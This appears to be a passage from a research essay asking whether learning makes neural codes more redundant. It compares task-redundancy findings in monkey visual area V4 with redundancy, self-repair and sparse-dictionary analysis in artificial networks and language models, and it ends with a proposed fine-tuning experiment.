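The falling average may still affect the monkeys' performance. Ni and colleagues found that the main pattern of shared variation in V4 predicted the monkeys' choices about as well as all the recorded activity did. They suggest that monkeys read V4 in a general way that suits many tasks, which would make them sensitive to variation that an ideal decoder for this one task could ignore. If so, learning could improve performance by reducing shared variation even while task redundancy increased.

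An earlier study, Gu and colleagues' *Perceptual learning reduces interneuronal correlations in macaque visual cortex* (2011), also measured noise correlations between pairs of neurons. Gu and colleagues recorded from the dorsal medial superior temporal area, which combines visual and other signals about self-motion. Correlations were weaker in monkeys trained to judge their direction of movement than in untrained monkeys that only had to keep their gaze fixed. But the reduction was uniform across pairs, and Gu and colleagues calculated that it would hardly change the accuracy of a decoder that used all the neurons. The study therefore does not show that learning made the population's information about the task less redundant.

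The closest precedent is Sanayei, Chen and colleagues (2018), *Perceptual learning of fine contrast discrimination changes neuronal tuning and population coding*. Two monkeys judged whether a pattern had more or less contrast than a standard of 30 per cent. The researchers recorded from 29 channels in one animal's V4 and 20 in the other's, and calculated noise correlations and Fisher information. Average noise correlations fell with training, but the gap between shuffled and actual information grew, so task redundancy increased, as it did in the study Liu and colleagues published eight years later.

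Sanayei and colleagues interpreted the gap differently. At the start of training, most channels carried almost no information about small differences in contrast, so correlations had little information to reduce. Once the channels became informative, the same kind of correlation could remove more information. They concluded that the fall in noise correlations probably helped, because more information would have been lost without it.

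The rise in the redundant percentage is the main reply to this argument. In the formula for N similar neurons, the redundant share is

(N − 1)ρ/(1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which does not contain J. If the neurons became more informative but their correlations stayed the same, redundancy would grow in absolute terms while its share stayed constant. In V4, the share rose from about zero to about half.

This reply does not rule out one version of Sanayei and colleagues' explanation. If the neurons share a noisy input, becoming more sensitive to the signal also makes them amplify that noise, which raises the correlations. In a simple model, the information in each neuron would have to increase about nineteenfold for the redundant share to rise from 5 to 50 per cent. Such a large change is unlikely here, because about 40 per cent of units distinguished the task's orientations significantly both early and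 late in training. Greater sensitivity could still account for part of the increase in redundancy.

Wang and Dragoi (2015), in *Rapid learning in visual cortical networks*, followed learning within single sessions of about 90 minutes, in which monkeys compared slightly rotated images. Neither the average firing rate in V4 nor the ability of single neurons to distinguish the images changed significantly. The coordination between a neuron's impulses and slow rhythms in the surrounding tissue rose by a median of 34 per cent. Wang and Dragoi did not measure shared information, so this rise does not show that redundancy increased. The lack of a significant gain in single neurons also differs from what Liu and colleagues found over weeks of training.

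The study most directly relevant to sparsity was in mice. In a 2021 preprint, Samuel Failor, Matteo Carandini and Kenneth Harris compared the responses of thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex before and after mice learned to discriminate between oriented gratings. Responses to the task gratings became sparser, and the average activity patterns they evoked became more nearly orthogonal. These measures concern average responses, but task redundancy also depends on how responses vary together from trial to trial. Even when two gratings evoke orthogonal average patterns, the neurons can share variation that resembles a change from one grating to the other. Learning could therefore make a code both sparser and more redundant about the task. Liu and colleagues did not report the sparsity of V4 responses, so we cannot tell from their results whether this happened in their monkeys.

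## Whether the cortical result carries over to artificial networks

The V4 result counts against sparse dictionaries only if a sparsity penalty lowers the kind of redundancy that grew between the monkeys' neurons, and if artificial networks develop the same redundancy as they learn.

### Redundant neurons and redundant features

Suppose 100 neurons all carry the same signal, which is 1 for a tenth of inputs and 0 otherwise, and each neuron's activity is 0.1 times the signal. Their separate entropies add up to 46.9 bits, but their joint entropy is 0.47 bits, so their total correlation is 46.4 bits. Yet the activation vector always lies along a single direction, with equal entries for all 100 neurons, so a sparse autoencoder can represent it with one latent whose activity is 1 when the signal is present. The L1 penalty is the same as if one neuron had carried the whole signal.

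If we rotate every activation vector, and rotate the encoder's weights and the dictionary's directions to match, the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty stay the same for any dictionary and any set of signals. The objective depends on how features combine and is unaffected by the number of neurons that carry each feature.

Task redundancy, the measure in the V4 study, does depend on which units one compares. In the earlier example of two neurons that prefer the same stimulus, task redundancy after learning was 1.5 units. If we instead describe the same activity by the sum and the difference of the two responses, the sum carries all 2.5 units of actual information, the difference carries none, and their noise is uncorrelated. Shuffling therefore doesn't change the information, so task redundancy is zero. For any population and any one task, some change of coordinates makes task redundancy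 zero.

A dictionary with a latent for the sum would therefore have no task redundancy, even though the neurons it describes have plenty. The first assumption does not hold in this case, and the V4 result alone does not show that sparse dictionaries fail.

### When shared information would matter

A dictionary could still learn the wrong latents if learning makes distinct features predict one another. Suppose a network has one feature for an edge in the left half of an image and another for an edge in the right half, with perpendicular directions of length 1. Each feature is present in 10 per cent of inputs. A faithful dictionary has one latent for each feature. A larger dictionary has latents for "left only", "right only" and "both", and reconstructs the activations just as well.

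| Relation between the features | Inputs with both | Total correlation | L1, faithful | L1, larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.194 |
| Dependent | 9% | 0.34 bits | 0.200 | 0.147 |

The combined latent reduces the penalty by 3 per cent when the features are independent and by 26 per cent when they usually occur together. If later layers still use the two features separately, the penalty favours the wrong dictionary much more strongly when the features usually occur together.

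Artificial networks can exploit correlations between features. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of text. The true features are therefore known, and they are correlated as words are in real language. When the code had few dimensions, or when training included weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the autoencoders gave related words overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". The usual account of superposition instead treats any overlap between directions as interference, which a network keeps small and filters out with a ReLU.

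The extreme case is two words that always occur together. A network can store both along one direction, each with a squared length of one half. When it reads either word back, half of the signal comes from each word. The squared weights add up to 1, compared with 2 if each word had its own perpendicular direction of length 1.

This resembles the sharing that Liu and colleagues propose for V4, where evidence about one part of an image changes the activity of neurons that represent another part, but here it arises without feedback. This sharing also makes directions overlap most for features that occur together, and Nelson and colleagues' theorem requires those directions to be close to perpendicular. The overlap is unlikely to help an autoencoder that already mixes correlated features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated one of their tests with small overlaps between the directions. With slightly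 too few active latents, the autoencoder still mixed the features according to the sign of their correlation, though the results were noisier.

Duplication among neurons matters when later components read only part of the population. Suppose 100 neurons carry the same signal, and one component reads the first 50 while another reads the rest. The two halves always agree on ordinary inputs, so the dictionary has one latent for both. But the network uses the two halves for different purposes, and intervening on the latent changes both at once. As with any two features that always occur together, only intervening on one without the other could reveal the distinction.

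### Which of the cortical conditions hold in a transformer

Liu and colleagues' explanation depends on several conditions in the monkeys' task and in the cortex. Language models most clearly meet the condition that inputs predict one another, as the parts of the monkeys' stimulus did. Text is full of such dependences, and language models are trained to use them. But these dependences are present from the first training step, whereas the monkeys encountered a new one. Fine-tuning a model on texts in which two normally unrelated attributes agree would be a closer parallel.

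An ordinary transformer has little feedback from later layers to earlier ones. Layer 20 cannot change the activity of layer 10 at the same token. It can affect layer 10 only at later tokens, by influencing what the model writes next. Liu and colleagues associate the feedforward view of perception, whose prediction failed in V4, with "modern deep learning".

Some newer designs are exceptions. Looped transformers apply the same layers repeatedly, so the result of one pass can alter early processing in the next. *Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026) lists Ouro, Loopie and LoopFormer as current language models in which each loop's output replaces the next loop's input. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that many such models settle into a constant cycle, with each loop repeating similar stages of computation. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes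 another kind of feedback, which passes internal states forward as the model generates text. Earlier states stay in memory unchanged, so a later conclusion can shape new tokens but cannot revise those states, whereas feedback to V4 might revise a neuron's response.

Each attention head and MLP neuron in a transformer has a weight for every dimension of the residual stream, so it is not limited to a small sample of units, and training can align its weights with a signal wherever it lies. In the V4 simulation, sharing information helped readouts from small samples most, and the full population lost information. An ordinary transformer therefore has less to gain from sharing. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models that are closer to the cortex in this respect, because training forces most of their weights to be zero. The parts of these models needed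 for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with similar prediction loss. Sparser weights also made activity in the residual stream sparser, which may counteract any pressure to copy information across units.

Redundancy in V4 depended mostly on whether the monkeys were performing the task. The nearest equivalent for a language model is an instruction. If the model reads from left to right, the instruction must come before the text to affect how the model processes it. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) studied embeddings, vectors that summarise whole texts, from models that receive an instruction with each text. Keeping less than 0.5 per cent of the dimensions reduced performance very little for classification and clustering, but retrieval was more sensitive to the reduction. An instruction may change how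 redundant a representation is, but these tasks also differ in their texts and scoring, so the comparison does not isolate the instruction's effect.

The last condition is noise. V4 neurons respond differently each time the same image appears, but a transformer's forward pass is normally deterministic, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) models it that way. With no variation between repetitions of an input, the covariance matrix in the Fisher information formula is zero and the formula has no finite value. A researcher can get around this by grouping different texts that share one property, such as a plural subject, and treating them as repetitions. The "noise" is then every other difference between the texts, so the result depends on which texts the researcher chooses.

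### Redundancy in trained networks

Image classifiers can develop redundancy without feedback or downstream units that sample only a few neurons. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, kept random groups of neurons in a network's last hidden layer and switched off the rest, without retraining. In one layer of 512 neurons, about 100 were enough to classify nearly all the training images correctly. The activity of a group that size was also enough to reconstruct the whole layer's activity almost perfectly, and the remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated.

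Doimo and colleagues call such groups clones. Clones appeared only in wide networks trained with weight decay until they made no training errors. In the network the researchers followed through training, the reconstruction errors became less correlated over the first 160 passes through the data. The clones then reached zero training error between passes 160 and 180. Learning therefore produced the copies, as the counterargument requires.

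But clones don't necessarily have task redundancy in the V4 sense. If neurons carry the same signal with independent noise, there are no correlations for shuffling to remove, so task redundancy is zero. If differences between images of the same category also count as noise, all the clones share that noise and task redundancy can be high. In either case, a dictionary doesn't need a latent for every clone. For the same images, the layer's activity had an intrinsic dimension of about 12, so about 12 numbers are enough to specify a point on the surface where the activity lies.

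In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained new classifiers on random subsets of neurons. With 20 per cent of the 2,048 neurons in one network's last hidden layer, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images was within 5 per cent of the accuracy with all of them. To keep 90 per cent of full performance, they could discard 90 per cent of the neurons for CIFAR-10 but only 20 per cent for a set of flower photographs with 102 categories. Penalties that decorrelated the neurons did not remove the redundancy. A random subset of neurons performed about as well as the same number of principal components, which suggests that the layer's activity varies mainly along a few directions spread over many neurons.

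More recent work on language models has found similar robustness. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) tested six text encoders on 26 tasks. They found that removing a random half of the dimensions reduced performance in retrieval and classification by less than 10 per cent. They saw much the same when they shortened the vectors that large language models use to predict the next token.

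Superposition can also produce such robustness, so the robustness does not prove that units duplicate one another. Suppose a space of 1,000 dimensions contains 20 active features of strength 1, with random directions. Interference in a reading along another feature's direction then has a standard deviation of √(20/1000), or 0.14. Removing half the dimensions and rescaling raises this only to 0.20, so most readings remain usable even though no dimension copies another.

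Estimates of intrinsic dimension need similar care. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) calculates a "redundancy ratio", the share of a model's embedding dimensions that exceeds the intrinsic dimension. In the Pythia models it ranged from about 90 to 98 per cent. The excess dimensions cannot necessarily be deleted, because a linear code may need more dimensions than the intrinsic dimension. For example, a curve that twists through three-dimensional space has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but a linear code needs all three coordinates to describe its points.

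### Redundancy, synergy and dropout

Partial information decomposition can measure shared information directly. It divides the information that two units carry about a target into three kinds. Redundant information is available from either unit, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together. For example, if the target is whether two random bits differ, all the information is synergistic, because neither bit alone gives any information about the target but the two together determine it.

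In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) applied this to networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons each. Redundancy in the hidden layers rose when the researchers trained with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. Learning several different tasks raised synergy instead. Dropout recreates one of the cortical conditions because any of a later neuron's inputs may be missing, so it helps if the same information reaches that neuron by several routes.

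Large language models, however, usually train without dropout. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) found that models trained without it performed better than models trained with it. One method of editing facts also worked better on the models trained without dropout, while another worked equally well on both. The researchers suggest that dropout leaves several independent copies of a fact, which an edit would have to find and change, but they did not look for these copies.

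Training also changes how redundancy is distributed across a language model. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, recorded the size of each attention head's output while models generated 100 tokens, and measured redundancy and synergy between pairs of heads. Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, and those in early and late layers were mostly redundant. In Pythia-1B, this pattern emerged during training. Noise harmed performance on mathematics problems most when added to the most synergistic heads and least when added to the most redundant ones.

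These results do not show whether total redundancy increased. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ranked the heads within each model, and a head's rank can change while the total stays the same or falls. They also reduced each head's output to one number, its size, so two heads could output different information and still appear redundant. Testing larger groups of units would be difficult because, as *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) notes, a full decomposition over all units is intractable.

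*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent example of neurons that share a function. Using ten million prompts, the researchers searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of MLP neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions. One group consists of six neurons in six different layers, and makes words that start with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing any one of them barely affected the prediction, but removing several disrupted it. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting".

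When they kept these six neurons and four others that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts, and switched off the rest of the 86,016 in those layers, the predictions barely changed. The median KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.05, compared with 4.99 when they removed the six. If the six neurons write along similar directions, their outputs add up in the residual stream, and a dictionary trained on a later layer could represent the total with one latent. But groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3 per cent of new prompts.

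### When later components compensate

If several units hold the same information, a network should withstand the loss of one. Researchers have repeatedly found such resilience in language models and call it self-repair. In a standard example, GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads are largely responsible for producing the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the gap between the scores for the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all 11 does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

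Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head in any test that examines heads one at a time in the intact model. Their method measures how much more a head matters once the main heads are removed, and it also identified useful backups in eight other models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found a similar recovery in models for tabular data after the researchers skipped, repeated or swapped layers, although one model usually failed to recover from changes to its early layers.

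A network can also compensate for a removed neuron without having a spare copy of it. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the score for the correct answer, a later neuron subtracts 2 in response, and the rest of the network adds 4, for a total of 7. If we remove the first neuron, the later one stops subtracting, so the total falls to 4, a loss of 3 instead of 5. The loss is 2 units smaller because the subtraction has stopped, not because another neuron has taken over the first one's function.

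Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair generally works this way. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true, and found that one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. They then weakened or reversed those neurons' signal in steps. Of 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion to its strength, and 52 of those opposed it. They saw no sign of a backup switching on at a threshold. In the GPT-2 circuit for names, seven of the ten heads they could test also responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and all seven opposed it.

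The two accounts differ on whether these heads are dormant until needed or already active, which matters for measuring redundancy. A measurement on the intact model could miss a dormant backup because its activity does not yet carry the answer. It would also count two units that oppose each other as redundant, because they carry much of the same information, even if neither could replace the other.

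Opposition also develops between whole layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven families of language model, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has just added to the residual stream. The contributions of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. OLMo 7B showed no consistent pattern after 5 per cent of training, but the reversal had begun to appear by 21 per cent. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

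Learning can therefore create dependence between components without feedback or copying. Patrawala and colleagues conclude that some of what a sparse autoencoder's dictionary finds at one layer may be a temporary candidate that the next layer removes. This may help explain why descriptions of latents are often imprecise.

### An experiment on both kinds of redundancy

None of these studies measures whether task redundancy grows among a language model's neurons as the model learns a task, or whether it then also grows among the latents of a sparse dictionary. To track both, researchers could fine-tune two copies of a language model on text with two attributes that affect different parts of the output. One attribute could be the subject's number, which affects the verb, and the other could be the text's formality, which affects word choice. In the first copy's training texts, plural subjects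 would usually occur in formal passages and singular ones in informal passages. In the second copy's texts, the two attributes would be independent.

At regular checkpoints, both copies would process the same test texts, in which the attributes are independent. For each attribute, the researchers would calculate task redundancy as in the V4 study, treating texts that share a value as repetitions. They would again use samples of a fixed size and correct for the limited number of texts. Comparing the results with those from randomly rotated activations would show how much they depend on the choice of units.

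Another problem is that separately trained dictionaries may not have matching latents, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found when analysing the weights that turn Pythia-160M's internal state into predictions. Separate autoencoders for 32 checkpoints gave no common set of latents at low levels of activity, and one trained on the final checkpoint failed on early ones. A joint dictionary with a separate encoder and decoder for each checkpoint worked on both early and late ones. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders for a similar purpose, but a standard crosscoder computes a single activity for each latent from all the checkpoints, so it would have to be modified to show how redundancy between latents changes. Separate dictionaries would still be a useful check, since a joint one might make training look more continuous than it was.

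A low task redundancy score for the latents would not be enough to show success. Suppose a dictionary has split "plural subject" into two latents. Each fires with strength 1 on a different half of the plural sentences and has independent noise with a variance of 0.01. The two latents have 3.7 units of shuffled information but 50 units of actual information, because their sum is an almost perfect signal. Task redundancy is therefore −46. A strongly negative value can indicate feature splitting or absorption.

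| Neurons' task redundancy | Latents' task redundancy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Does not rise | Any | The network did not develop the cortical effect |
| Rises | Stays near zero | One latent may have gathered the copies |
| Rises | Also rises | Several latents share information about the attribute |
| Rises | Becomes strongly negative | The dictionary has split the attribute |

Comparing the two copies would show whether the dependence between attributes caused the change. Researchers would still need to intervene on the model to establish which features it uses. If changing the direction for subject number alters the verb but not the formality of the words, the model represents the two attributes separately, and a dictionary that merges them is wrong. A combined latent is correct if the model has merged them.

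Variants of the experiment could test the cortical conditions one at a time. A looped model would add a form of feedback, and a weight-sparse model would have downstream units that each take input from only a few others. Researchers could test dropout by starting from the models that Liu, Bauer and Manning have released. To imitate the difference between performing a task and passive viewing, they could put an instruction about subject number before the test texts in half the trials and an unrelated instruction of the same length in the other half.
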